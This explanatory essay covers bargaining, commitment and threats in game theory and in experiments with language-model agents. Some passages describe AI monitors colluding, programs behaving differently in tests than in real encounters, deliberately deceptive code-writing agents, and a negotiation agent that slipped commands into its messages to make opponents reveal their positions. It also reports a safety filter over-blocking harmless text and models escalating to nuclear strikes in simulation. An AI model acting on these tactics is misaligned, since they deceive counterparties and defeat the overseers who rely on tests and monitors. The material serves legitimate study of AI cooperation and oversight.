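Suppose two people are dividing 10 units, which lose value at 10 percent a round, and both demand 7. Either could give in and get 3. Waiting another round loses about 0.3 but gains 4 if the other gives in. Waiting and conceding are therefore equally good if the other side has a 7.5 percent chance (0.3/4) of conceding each round, and in equilibrium both sides concede at this rate. As the standoff continues, each increasingly suspects that the other is truly obstinate. If 5 percent of people are obstinate,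 then after about 40 rounds both sides are certain that they face an obstinate opponent, and nobody concedes after that. Most pairs settle much sooner, after six or seven rounds on average. But each rational bargainer can still expect only 3, the same as from giving in immediately, because the delay destroys the rest.

The truly obstinate do almost as well as their imitators here. They do worse only when they meet one another, because an imitator would eventually give in and get 3 units. By round 40, those units are worth only about 0.05, and only one meeting in 20 is of this kind, so the average difference is less than 0.003. *The Power of Outside Options in the Presence of Obstinate Types* (Heggedal, Helland and Knutsen, 2022) cites a 2003 result by Abreu and Sethi that selection doesn't eliminate obstinate types if rational players' more complicated strategy lowers their payoff even very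 slightly, provided the population starts with some obstinate types whose demands are compatible. In the example, if flexibility reduces a player's payoff by 0.05 per bargain, the two kinds do equally well when about 17 percent of people are truly obstinate.

Greedy demands make it harder to build a reputation. Suppose one person demands 7 and the other demands 5. The greedy one could have 5 immediately, so he will wait only if the other is quite likely to give in soon. When she doesn't, he quickly becomes convinced she never will. If 1 percent of those making each demand are truly obstinate, the greedy one gives in at the very start 84 percent of the time. If only one in 10,000 is, he gives in at the start 97 percent of the time.

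Abreu and Gul found that delay disappears as truly obstinate bargainers become very rare. If there are also many different obstinate demands that other bargainers can imitate, the division depends only on how patient the two sides are. Equally patient bargainers split evenly, and one who discounts the future twice as fast as the other gets half as much.

This prediction depends on the obstinate types having no choice about what to demand. *Optimally Stubborn* (Sanktjohanser 2022) lets them choose their opening demand, though they still cannot back down from it. A political leader may be in this position if he privately knows that retreating would ruin him at home. When true obstinacy is rare, rational bargainers can then get any feasible payoff, and delays can be any length. The outcome depends on which demands people take as a sign of obstinacy, so an unattractive demand may be worth making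 if others find it especially convincing.

### Imitation in the laboratory

Embrey, Fréchette and Lehrer (2015) tested Abreu and Gul's theory with a simple game. As Heggedal and colleagues describe it, two players each made a demand, and if the demands were incompatible, they repeatedly chose between insisting and giving in. High demands were much more common when some players were computer programs that always insisted on a high demand.

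Heggedal and colleagues had 392 students in Norway and Denmark take turns proposing how to divide a sum that shrank by 10 percent each round. Players could change their offers during the negotiation, and some could walk away. In some groups, a player had a one-in-four chance of facing a program that always demanded 70 percent. Everyone knew about these programs, but players couldn't tell whether they were facing one.

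| | Opening demands of 70% | Average delay between human players |
|---|---|---|
| **With programs, no exit** | 45% | 1.6 rounds |
| **With programs, exit allowed** | 13% | 0.3 rounds |

Some players could leave with a third of the original sum, an amount that shrank at the same rate. This was more than the 30 percent that the programs left them, so a rational player would leave instead of giving in, and there was nothing to gain by pretending to be a program.

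When there were no programs to copy, the option to leave barely changed the share of opening demands above two-thirds, which was about 11 percent without it and 10 percent with it. Heggedal and colleagues suspect that players imitate obstinacy only when they agree on what it looks like. Embarrassment seems to matter less, since revealing after each game whether the opponent had been a person changed the share of demands for 70 percent by less than one percentage point.

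The option to leave didn't reduce waste overall, because people used it too much. Some left when offered more than a third, apparently because they disliked the unequal split. When players in the groups with programs could leave, departures of all kinds accounted for over 80 percent of the losses.

Inspection would prevent imitation more directly. In the example with two demands of 7, a bargainer who could see that the other was truly obstinate would immediately accept 3. An exposed imitator would have to settle for an even split. The truly obstinate would then get 7 from every flexible opponent instead of just under 3. Poulsen similarly finds that selection eliminates tough responders in the ultimatum game unless proposers can see their commitment.

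### Paying to look

Between these extremes, people can find out what others are like, but it takes effort. Frank's 1987 paper on the value of a conscience argued that honest people and cheats will then coexist. If almost everyone is honest, checking isn't worth the effort, and cheats do well. As cheats become more common, checking becomes worthwhile, and the cheats stop spreading.

Suppose two honest partners earn 3 each from a joint venture, while a cheat takes 5 and leaves an honest partner with nothing. Anyone can work alone and earn 1, and it costs 0.2 to find out whether a partner is honest. Checking is worthwhile only if more than 20 percent of people are cheats. Below that level, nobody checks, and the cheats spread. Above it, honest people check and avoid the cheats, whose numbers fall (unless there were hardly any honest people to begin with). The population settles at 20 percent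 cheats, with everyone averaging 2.4. If checking cost 0.1, there would be 10 percent cheats and everyone would average 2.7.

The same reasoning applies to threats. The earlier threat-fulfiller demands 8 out of 10 and will otherwise leave both sides with −100. If some threateners are bluffing, and a target who exposes a bluff gets an even split, then a target who can't check does better to give in when there is even a 3 percent chance that the threat is real. This threshold falls as the threatened loss grows. By contrast, someone considering the joint venture without checking needs at least a 33 percent chance that the partner is honest.

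But this benefits bluffers at least as much as genuine threateners, who follow through. As long as nobody checks, both get 8 when a target gives in, but only genuine threateners sometimes have to carry out a ruinous threat, so bluffers gradually replace them. If checking a threat lowers a target's payoff by 0.3, targets start checking once more than 10 percent of threateners are bluffing. Exposed bluffers get 5 while genuine threateners still get 8, so selection keeps about 90 percent of threateners genuine. A smaller loss from checking raises this share further. In this example, inspection keeps most threats genuine but doesn't protect targets from them.

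### When the ability to deceive evolves

Selection may also improve agents' ability to hide what they are like. Heller and Mohlin (2019), in *Coevolution of Deception and Preferences*, model agents that inherit preferences and a level of cunning. More cunning agents bear a larger fitness penalty, for instance because cunning requires a bigger brain or leaves less time to learn other skills. When two agents with different levels meet, the more cunning one has some chance of deceiving the other. If it does, it sees exactly what the other wants and can make the other believe anything about what the deceiver will do. Otherwise, both see each other's preferences.

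Heller and Mohlin found that in almost every game, a population can be stable only if everyone behaves efficiently, meaning that each pair gets the highest possible total payoff. The same kind of newcomers that ended the overfishing can invade a wasteful population here, as long as they are as cunning as the most cunning residents.

In games where players can punish each other, however, efficient behavior is stable only if the gain from departing from it is less than the effective cost of deception. This is the lowest value, across all levels of cunning, of a level's cost divided by its chance of fooling the least cunning agents.

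In the Prisoner's Dilemma used earlier, a player gains 2 by defecting against a cooperator. If cunning lowers a player's payoff by 1 and works 40 percent of the time, a deceiver gives up 2.5 for each success, so cooperation is stable. If it works 60 percent of the time, a deceiver gives up only about 1.7 for each success, so deceivers can invade and no population is stable. In Chicken, a driver gains only 1 by going straight when the other swerves, so mutual swerving is stable at both success rates.

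In these stable populations, everyone has the lowest level of cunning, so the threat of a good liar appearing matters even when none are present. In games where one side's gain is always the other's loss, such as rock-paper-scissors, different levels of cunning can coexist because more cunning players win more often, but their cunning also reduces their fitness more.

Heller and Mohlin mention another interpretation of the model, suggested by a referee, that is closer to Parfit's island. Cunning becomes social rank, and a higher-ranking agent has some chance of enslaving a lower-ranking one. The master can make the slave do anything the slave would have some reason to do under some circumstances. The mathematics is the same, so efficient behavior survives if rank reduces fitness enough compared with the chance of enslaving others. The model still doesn't include an agent that makes a threat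 and later has to carry it out. The results also depend on equally cunning agents seeing each other's preferences perfectly, an assumption that Heller and Mohlin call critically important.

### Knowing only something about the other program

Programs can also have partial information about each other. In Duclaux and colleagues' model, a program receives a list of the programs it might be facing, with a probability for each. It works out which of them it would cooperate with, and cooperates if their total probability is at least its level of caution. With a caution of 0.8, for example, it cooperates only if those programs have a total probability of at least 0.8.

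This makes even wary programs such as FairBot vulnerable to cheating, because the real opponent may be one of the less likely programs on the list.

Duclaux and colleagues tested the same eight programs in a Prisoner's Dilemma. Mutual cooperation earns each player 2, and mutual defection earns each 0. A lone defector gets 3 and its victim loses 1. They measured transparency on a scale from 0 to 1, as the fraction of a program's uncertainty about its opponent's identity that the information it receives removes. In one version, the information reflected how similarly programs behaved, and in the other, how similar their source code was.

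Full cooperation appeared suddenly as transparency rose. With a caution of 0.8 and information about behavior, mutual defection was the only equilibrium outcome at a transparency of 0.47. At 0.48, full cooperation became an equilibrium too, and every simulated population reached it under the replicator equation. With a caution of 0.5, the transparency threshold was 0.14 for information about behavior and 0.07 for information about code. Programs that required certainty before cooperating needed full transparency.

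Below the threshold, populations nearly always ended in mutual defection, but in a few narrow ranges they kept cycling through partial cooperation. The sharp threshold depends on an assumption about an unsolved problem in logic. Under the opposite assumption, high transparency still sustained cooperation, but there was no single threshold.

None of these eight programs can extort, so the game contains no threats and the experiment doesn't show whether greater transparency would also help extorters. In Duclaux and colleagues' main application, cooperation represents collusion between AI systems that are supposed to check each other, so more transparency makes matters worse.

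One of their theorems does apply to other games. If both players can change what their programs do without changing what the other side observes, then, leaving aside randomized choices, the possible outcomes are exactly the equilibria of the game without inspection. In the Prisoner's Dilemma that means only mutual defection, and in Chicken it means the two outcomes where one driver goes straight and the other swerves. Hiding the programs therefore makes cooperation impossible in the Prisoner's Dilemma. In Chicken, one driver can still get its way at the other's expense, but neither can use a visible commitment to guarantee that it will be the one who does.

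The theorem also shows a weakness of testing a program instead of reading it. If the other side sees only how the program behaves in a set of tests, the owner can change how it behaves in every other situation without being caught. Testing discourages cheating only if the program can't distinguish a test from a real encounter.

### Is ruthlessness easier to verify than kindness?

Imperfect inspection arguably favors ruthless agents. A rule such as "always refuse" is short, and anyone can check it. Kindness often requires judgment about what would help, who deserves it and when an exception is justified. If opponents can verify only simple rules, they may believe the ruthless agent and doubt the kind one.

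*Commitment and credibility in multipolar AI scenarios* provides some support for this, noting that simple automatic mechanisms suit destructive threats well but may be unable to represent complicated trade agreements. The Soviet Union, for instance, apparently built a nuclear control system that sensors alone could trigger, so it could retaliate with little human involvement.

One program that Duclaux and colleagues studied shows how an exception can make kindness hard to prove. The program defects if it finds a proof that its opponent is one particular program, and otherwise it cooperates. It would cooperate with FairBot, which cooperates only if it can prove that its opponent will. But to prove this, FairBot has to prove that the other program's search will fail. That may be impossible within the allowed proof length, and FairBot would then defect against a program that was going to cooperate.

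No experiment has established that ruthlessness is easier to verify, and the case against that claim is at least as strong as the case for it. Many decent rules are short, such as "always demand exactly half" or "cooperate with anyone who will provably cooperate". The difficulty with exceptions also affects retaliators, since an opponent may be unable to prove that a program will defect when that program's own search for a proof fails.

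Ruthlessness also takes judgment once it goes beyond flat refusal. A retaliator has to recognize an attack, and unusual weather has nearly caused nuclear warning systems to set off launches by mistake. An extorter has to convince its target that it will hold back if the target complies.

Verification also often requires both sides to cooperate. A potential trading partner has good reason to spend time checking an agent's intentions, but the target of a threat may prefer not to hear about it. *Commitment and credibility in multipolar AI scenarios* therefore considers commitments to help others more feasible than commitments to extort them, except when a simple mechanism is enough. It gives the example of a kidnapper, who could hardly hire a lawyer to write an enforceable contract obliging him to kill his hostages if nobody pays.

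The essay also suggests that several AI systems that can't read one another might jointly build a far more capable system to check their commitments. This arbitrator could refuse to certify threats, and most of those paying for it would probably want it to. But it would be expensive and might be unable to understand very complex minds.

### What can others read in an AI agent?

Others might inspect an AI agent's code, its weights or a written specification of how it should behave. An ordinary program's code determines what it will do, although readers can misunderstand it, as language models sometimes do. The behavior of an agent built on a neural network depends mostly on its weights, the numbers that training has adjusted. Anyone with a copy of the weights can run them, but very few people could look at them and see a disposition to retaliate. A specification is easy to read, but it describes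 the behavior the developer wants, which training may not have produced.

*Commitment and credibility in multipolar AI scenarios* compares inspecting an AI to reading a brain. Biologists have mapped the wiring of a worm with 302 neurons, but after years of work they still can't fully emulate it. A commenter objected that the map lacks the strengths of the connections, which an AI's weights would provide. The commenter also thought advanced AIs might find it easier to examine one another than to hide their intentions.

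According to the essay, AIs may eventually redesign themselves to be easier to read, because others would then trust them more. If so, early systems would be poor at making commitments and later ones would be much better. But a system could secretly start a process before it became readable, and an inspector who examined only the finished design would miss it.

Even perfect inspection doesn't make an agent's threat credible if an operator can retrain the agent, give it new instructions or overrule it afterwards. The essay describes a related problem with delegation. A company can deter rivals by hiring a manager whose only task is to keep it in the market, whatever this does to profits, but only if the rivals believe that the owners won't replace him when the fight becomes expensive.

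An operator who can step in makes an agent's promises and threats less credible, though perhaps not equally. The operator has a strong reason to stop a threat from being carried out if it would ruin him too, whereas breaking a promise may bring him a quick profit but lose him future business.

### Proving which system is running

An opponent may also doubt that the system it inspected is the one it faces. Sun, Stephenson and colleagues (2023), in *Cooperative AI via Decentralized Commitment Devices*, point out that some methods for training cooperative agents assume access to the opponent's parameters, and so need proof that the opponent is using them. Owners may not want to reveal their parameters, so they might ask a trusted intermediary to vouch for which parameters are in use. But the intermediary could take a bribe to lie, and no single agent could prove it.

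Cryptography can replace the intermediary. The owner publishes a digital fingerprint of the weights, which commits the owner to them without revealing them. Each time the system acts, it also produces a zero-knowledge proof that weights matching the fingerprint produced the output. Others can check this proof without learning anything else about the weights. According to Sun and colleagues, such methods could handle networks as large as GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, by 2023, but they made running the network 10 to 20 times slower.

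A proof of this kind shows which system is running but not how it will decide. It would assure a target that the demand comes from the extorter it read about, or a partner that a known cooperator hasn't been swapped for a cheat. If nobody understands the weights, the proof guarantees only that the same weights are still running.

An easier method is to watch for broken commitments and punish them. One way to do this is with a smart contract, a program on a blockchain (a shared record kept by many computers) that makes payments automatically when certain conditions are met. An agent puts down a deposit and loses it if it breaks its word, much as Schelling's house-buyer would lose his bet. Sun and colleagues warn that this approach fails when a single breach can be extremely profitable, and mention an incident in which someone exploited such a weakness and caused a $20 million loss.

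Deposits would suit promises better than the most destructive threats. In the Prisoner's Dilemma used earlier, cheating a cooperator gains 2, so a deposit of slightly more than 2 makes a promise to cooperate believable. The threat-fulfiller who demands 8 out of 10 would get −100 by carrying out his threat and 5 by backing down to an even split, so he would need a deposit of more than 105. Deposits could still support threats that would do the threatener little harm. If carrying out the threat left him with −1, a deposit of slightly more than 6 would be enough.

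Blockchains have intermediaries too. Whoever decides the order in which transactions take effect can read the pending ones, simulate the results and insert a profitable transaction just before or after them. Agents that publish their commitments on a blockchain may therefore be visible to someone whose own strategy they can't see.

The devices could also start new commitment races. Sun and colleagues expect agents to compete to make the commitment that the others must adapt to, for instance by flooding the network so that rivals' commitments don't get through. They also cite experiments in which agents learned to write binding contracts for one another. Some ended with one agent proposing a contract that gave it nearly all the gains from cooperation.

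## What happened when language models competed with strategies open to view?

In *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game*, Glass (2026) held a tournament between nine strategies, each a plain statement of how an agent will behave. In a dictator game, one player decides alone how to divide a sum of money, and the other must accept the result. In Glass's version, the dictator reads the recipient's strategy first, then either shares the money equally or takes it all. A language model, Claude Opus 4.6, makes each decision by applying the dictator's text to the recipient's. Every strategy played every other strategy and a copy of itself, once in each role.

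There are 60 units to divide, and v units are worth ln(1 + v), so each extra unit is worth less than the one before. A dictator who takes everything gets 4.11 and leaves the recipient nothing. One who splits the units evenly gets 3.43, and so does the recipient. Sharing lowers the dictator's payoff by 0.68 and raises the recipient's by 3.43, about five times as much. If the strategies were hidden, nobody could gain by sharing, so "always take" would score best.

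| Strategy | Rule as dictator | Shares with | Receives from | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mirror | Share with anyone who would share with me | 8 of 9 | 8 of 9 | 59.06 |
| Cooperation coalition | Take from selfish and from overly generous strategies | 3 | 7 | 59.01 |
| Chivalry | Treat others as they would treat someone who always shares | 5 | 7 | 57.65 |
| Conditional cooperator | Share with strategies that reciprocate | 7 | 7 | 56.30 |
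| Anti-exploiter | Share with strategies that seem kind or cooperative | 8 | 7 | 55.62 |
| Universalizability | Share if copies of the other strategy would share with each other | 8 | 7 | 55.62 |
| Intelligence | Share if the other's decisions depend on whom it meets | 7 | 6 | 52.86 |
| Generous | Always share | 9 | 5 | 48.08 |
| Selfish | Always take | 0 | 1 | 40.43 |

Selfish comes last because only Generous shares with it. Generous does little better, since it shares with everyone and four of the nine strategies take from it.

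Mirror is a version of FairBot written in plain English. When two Mirrors meet, each will share if the other will, so both sharing and both taking are equally consistent outcomes. Proving that two FairBots cooperate requires Löb's theorem, but here the language model picked sharing without a proof. Glass defends this choice on the grounds that whoever wrote such a text evidently intended it.

Two other models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, agreed with 79 and 78 of the 81 decisions. The disagreements were all about borderline classifications, such as whether the coalition should count Anti-exploiter and Universalizability as overly generous. If the coalition had shared with both, its score would have fallen to 57.65, tying it with Chivalry in the ranking.

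### Why harshness toward givers pays

The coalition takes from five strategies that Mirror shares with, gaining 0.68 each time, or 3.38 in total. Four of the five (Anti-exploiter, Universalizability, Intelligence and Generous) share with the coalition anyway. Only Chivalry retaliates, because it sees how the coalition would treat an agent that always shares. The coalition loses 3.43 because Chivalry doesn't share with it, so it finishes 0.05 behind Mirror.

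So the coalition's harshness helps it as long as few of the other entrants penalize that harshness. Mirror doesn't, because it responds only to how the coalition treats Mirror. A tenth entrant could easily have changed the order at the top. Another copy of Generous would have put the coalition 0.63 ahead of Mirror, and another copy of Chivalry would have left the coalition about 2.8 behind.

The coalition's rule also solves a problem that threat-ignorers face. In a population where everyone shares, unconditional givers normally earn as much as conditional cooperators, so nothing stops them from spreading and making selfishness profitable again. When the coalition is present, unconditional givers earn less than conditional cooperators, even if no selfish strategies are left. In Chicken, threat-fulfillers gave firm drivers a similar advantage over yielding ones.

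In both cases, the agents that keep exploiters out are also willing to exploit agents that are too soft. The coalition takes from strategies that would never have taken from it, though this isn't extortion, because the coalition makes no demands and its victims can't earn better treatment.

### Two stable populations

Glass studied selection by repeatedly recalculating each strategy's share of the population. A strategy's next share is proportional to e^(βf), where f is its average payoff in the current population and β is the strength of selection. With weak selection (β = 1), all nine strategies survive, with shares ranging from 20 percent for Mirror to under 2 percent for Selfish. With strong selection (β = 20), the population can settle in either of two states.

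In the first, which Glass calls enforcement, Mirror, the coalition and Conditional cooperator each make up about a third of the population, and unconditional givers have almost died out. Everyone shares with everyone else and averages 6.87 per pairing. A newcomer that always shared would average 4.58, because two-thirds of the others would take from it.

In the second, protection, Mirror makes up 30 percent, Chivalry 19 percent, and Anti-exploiter, Universalizability and Generous 17 percent each. Generous earns as much as the others because almost nobody takes from it. The coalition would gain 0.68 from each Generous, Anti-exploiter or Universalizability it met, but lose 2.76 with each Chivalry, because the two would take from each other. It would average about 6.69, slightly less than the strategies already present. Selfish would average about 4.7, so it couldn't return even with givers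 in the population.

Of 2,000 random starting populations, 79.6 percent ended in enforcement and 20.4 percent in protection. The outcome depended mostly on the starting shares of Chivalry and the coalition. To prevail, Chivalry needed roughly 10 percent of the population plus 1.3 times the coalition's share. If all nine strategies start equally common, the coalition averages 6.56 and Chivalry 6.41. With selection this strong, that small difference makes the coalition 20 times as common as Chivalry after one step, and Chivalry nearly disappears before its retaliation can have much effect.

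A gentler process might give Chivalry more time, so the 80–20 split shouldn't be taken as a general estimate of how often givers survive. The rule also leaves out luck, which helped undermine the even split in Dawid and Dermietzel's simulations.

Conditional cooperators take from Generous, so Chivalry takes from them, but they still share with Chivalry. Starting with many conditional cooperators therefore helps Chivalry spread and makes the population more likely to end in protection, where conditional cooperators die out.

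Total welfare in the two populations differs by only 0.3 percent. Yet Chivalry and the coalition take from each other whenever they meet, even though both reward cooperation and punish selfishness. They end up in a fight that wastes far more than either side's preferred outcome would, like the two AIs in Kokotajlo's example that define fairness differently.

Protection is also the more fragile of the two. It can't sustain itself with fewer than about 26 units to divide, and it stops being stable if about 11 percent of the people choosing strategies care only about everyone's total earnings.

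Glass also examined which strategy a group of such altruists should choose together, given that self-interested authors would adapt to their choice. Chivalry, Mirror and the coalition nearly tied for first. Generous came eighth of nine because its presence encourages others to choose strategies that exploit it.

All this assumes that sharing creates value. If a unit were worth the same no matter how many a player already had, sharing would only move value from one player to another. If sharing destroyed value, Selfish would take over.

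### Programs that language models write for each other

In Glass's tournament, a language model applied strategies it had not chosen. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025), models wrote their own strategies as computer programs that could read the opponent's code.

The researchers first tested whether models can tell what a program will do. The models read 239 programs for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and predicted whether each would cooperate for ten rounds with an opponent that always cooperates. The best model, o4-mini, was right 88 percent of the time when the researchers removed comments and class names that hinted at the program's behavior, and 84 percent of the time when they replaced nearly every name in the code with a random string. These were 2025 models, and newer ones can probably do better.

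The test measures how a program treats an opponent that never fights back, which is also the question Chivalry addresses. It doesn't measure whether a program would retaliate or give in to pressure. Models also had more trouble predicting programs that randomize. This could be a handicap for extorters, which have to randomize in a single round of the Prisoner's Dilemma.

In the main experiment, two copies of Kimi K2, an open-weight model, wrote programs to play against each other for ten rounds. They then saw the results and each other's code, and wrote new programs. Each match had ten such stages, and the researchers ran ten matches for each pairing. The agents differed only in their instructions:

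- Cooperative agents were to score as highly as they could by cooperating, without deceiving or harming the opponent, but could defend themselves.
- Deceptive agents were to score as highly as they could and could mislead the opponent, including through the way they wrote their code.
- Payoff maximizers were only to score as highly as they could.

The pairs played either the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma or the Coin Game, in which two players move around a grid collecting red and blue coins. A player gains one point for taking any coin, but if the coin is the opponent's color, the opponent loses two points.

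All three types generally did best against cooperative agents, though they exploited these agents only moderately. The deceptive agents tried hardest to exploit their opponents and were the only ones that used feints much, but they gained little from this.

In one Coin Game, a deceptive agent planned to predict its opponent's next move and choose the best reply. It meant to hide this behind a decoy function that looked like a simple rule for chasing coins, but the program it wrote left out the decoy and predicted the opponent's move openly.

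Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner used the average payoffs from such matches in the replicator equation. In the Coin Game, payoff maximizers took over from every starting mixture, eliminating both the cooperative and the deceptive agents. In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, all-cooperative and all-deceptive populations were both stable, so the outcome depended on which types were common at the start. They suggest that cooperative agents did better there because tit-for-tat is easy to program, whereas reciprocity on the Coin Game's grid is not.

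This is some evidence that selection among readable programs doesn't reliably favor kindness. It is weaker evidence about the effect of readability itself, because the study had no matching contest with hidden code. The programs also examined their opponents' code most in the first stage and much less afterward, when the models could adjust to earlier results, so selection acted in large part on ordinary learning from experience.

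A smaller experiment relied more directly on reading code. Pairs of agents running DeepSeek-V3 separately wrote programs meant to cooperate with similar programs. The programs cooperated in 85.5 percent of their moves, and in 305 of the 306 cases where both had cooperated in the previous round. Tennenholtz's program, which cooperates only with an exact copy of itself, would have defected in most of these matches.

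### Negotiators with hidden instructions

A much larger contest shows how tough and friendly agents do when they can't read each other's instructions. *Advancing AI Negotiations* (Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues, 2025) describes a competition in which 253 people wrote instructions for agents running on GPT-4o-mini. The agents held about 120,000 negotiations over a lease, a job offer and the sale of a chair, and either side could walk away. Another model rated how much each set of instructions emphasized warmth and dominance.

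Warm agents reached deals more often but got less from the deals they made. In the lease and job negotiations, their extra deals more than made up for this. Dominant agents got more from the deals they reached, though the two sides together gained less in the lease and job negotiations. Unlike the tough bargainers in Heifetz and Segev's model, dominant agents didn't clearly lose deals. However, their instructions were hidden, so opponents could react only to what the dominant agents said.

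The agent that claimed the most value got around this by inspecting its opponents without their consent. It slipped commands into its messages that made them reveal their bargaining positions, then used what it learned to press for better terms. The other agents rated it among the worst 4 percent to deal with.

The best all-round agent prepared carefully and had safeguards against leaking its plans. It reached a deal in 81 percent of its negotiations, claimed more value than 93 percent of the other agents, and was among the best liked. Both of these agents tried to protect or discover a negotiator's private limits. DiGiovanni and Clifton suggest that an agent can keep those limits secret and still let others see whether it bargains fairly.

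When agents meet repeatedly, seeing each other's actions may be enough for cooperation, even if they can't see each other's strategies. In *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games*, Yao, Chen and Zhang (2026) had language models bid for shares of a resource. In a two-player example, each player gained 0.5 per round if both bid selfishly and 0.9 if both bid much less. The models learned to bid less, but with more players they did so only if they could see each other's individual bids. Their instructions had pointed out the benefits of cooperating and told them to punish anyone who exploited them.

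### Threats in simulated nuclear crises

None of the contests above involved serious threats. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had three models, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games. Each turn, both sides announced what they intended to do and then chose an action, which didn't have to match the announcement. Neither saw the other's announcement or action until the turn was over.

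Threats seldom worked. After 268 nuclear-level actions, which ranged from announcing that nuclear weapons were under consideration to using them, the opponent de-escalated only 25 percent of the time. After a tactical nuclear strike or more severe action, the figure was 18 percent. The models never chose any of the eight kinds of concession available to them, which ranged from a symbolic gesture to complete surrender. The mildest thing they did was return their forces to their starting positions.

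The rules and scenarios discouraged giving in, which may partly explain why the models appeared to ignore threats. The side that acted more aggressively in a turn gained territory, and a large enough lead won the game. In one scenario, leaders were told that backing down would make their allies defect, and in another, that losing would mean the end of their government. The 25 percent figure covers attacks as well as threats, and it measures whether the opponent became less aggressive, not whether it met a demand.

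The models also could not bind themselves to do what they announced. GPT-5.2 and Claude did roughly what they said they would about three-quarters of the time, and Gemini only half the time. Payne found that the few threats that worked came from players who had already shown they would follow through.

Credible restraint could be a disadvantage. In games without a deadline, GPT-5.2 reliably announced and practiced restraint, and lost all four games against the other models, which had learned that they could safely escalate. Under a deadline, it won six games out of eight. In one of these, it held back for 18 turns and launched multiple nuclear strikes on the next turn, and a simulated accident turned the strikes into all-out nuclear war. Its opponent, Gemini, had just predicted a conventional attack, citing GPT-5.2's record. An agent's behavior before a deadline may reveal little about what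 it will do when time runs out, whereas a readable rule could cover that case.

Payne also argues that being believed can speed up a conflict. When Claude played against itself, both sides were highly credible, and the game reached the nuclear level on turn 4 and ended on turn 7. GPT-5.2 was just as credible against itself, but that game lasted all 40 turns without going beyond nuclear signaling. With one game of each kind, the comparison mainly suggests that it matters what agents are credibly committed to.

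### The experiment that is missing

In the two open-strategy studies, no player could enforce a demand by threatening the kind of harm Parfit had in mind, which leaves the threatener worse off too. A dictator always gains by taking everything, as does a player who defects in a single round of the Prisoner's Dilemma, and taking an opponent's coin in the Coin Game earns a point. The studies therefore can't show whether selection would spread a willingness to carry out such threats. Duclaux and colleagues' eight programs couldn't make such threats either.

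Glass's dictators also can't ask for 80 percent, since they must take either half or everything. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner's agents could in principle have written extortionate programs like Press and Dyson's, but the researchers' categories didn't distinguish extortion from other attempts to exploit an opponent.

The range of strategies was narrow as well. Glass's nine texts contain about 500 words altogether, and the tournament rules prohibited secret handshakes, which would have let exploiters recognize and spare each other. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner's three types came from three short prompts.

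A better test would put costly threats into a contest like Glass's. Two players could divide 10 units, with the first making a demand and possibly a threat, and the second accepting or refusing. The numbers used earlier for Parfit's threat-fulfiller would do as a starting point:

| Outcome | First player | Second player |
|---|---|---|
| The second player accepts a demand for 8 | 8 | 2 |
| The second player refuses and the first backs down to an even split | 5 | 5 |
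| The second player refuses and the first carries out the threat | −100 | −100 |

Each entrant would write rules for both roles, and each player could read the other's rules. The entrants should include agents that always give in, always refuse or sometimes refuse. Some threateners should spare anyone who would refuse, while others should threaten everyone. People could submit strategies to compete for prizes, and language models could vary the successful ones, so that the outcome would depend less on the organizers' choices.

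The same entrants would also have to play with their rules hidden, because only that comparison would show what difference inspection makes. The harm that threateners suffer from carrying out a threat should vary too, because refusing some of the time works less well when that harm is small.

Selection would need to run for a long time, with new threateners appearing throughout, to show whether refusal becomes rarer when no one is making threats.

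With threats, using a language model as the judge would be harder than in Glass's tournament. Suppose one player threatens only those who would give in, and the other gives in only to those who would carry out their threats. Two outcomes are then consistent. The first player could threaten and the second give in, or the first could hold back because the second would refuse. With two Mirrors, the judge could choose the outcome that was better for both, but here its interpretation would decide who wins. The experiment would therefore need several judges and a record of how often they disagreed.

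A judge might also decline to carry out a threat that a strategy clearly calls for. In Glass's tournament, Claude Fable 5's safety filters mistakenly blocked eight rounds involving Chivalry's harmless text, and another model had to decide them. The organizers could avoid this problem and make threats as binding as the theory assumes by having ordinary code carry them out.
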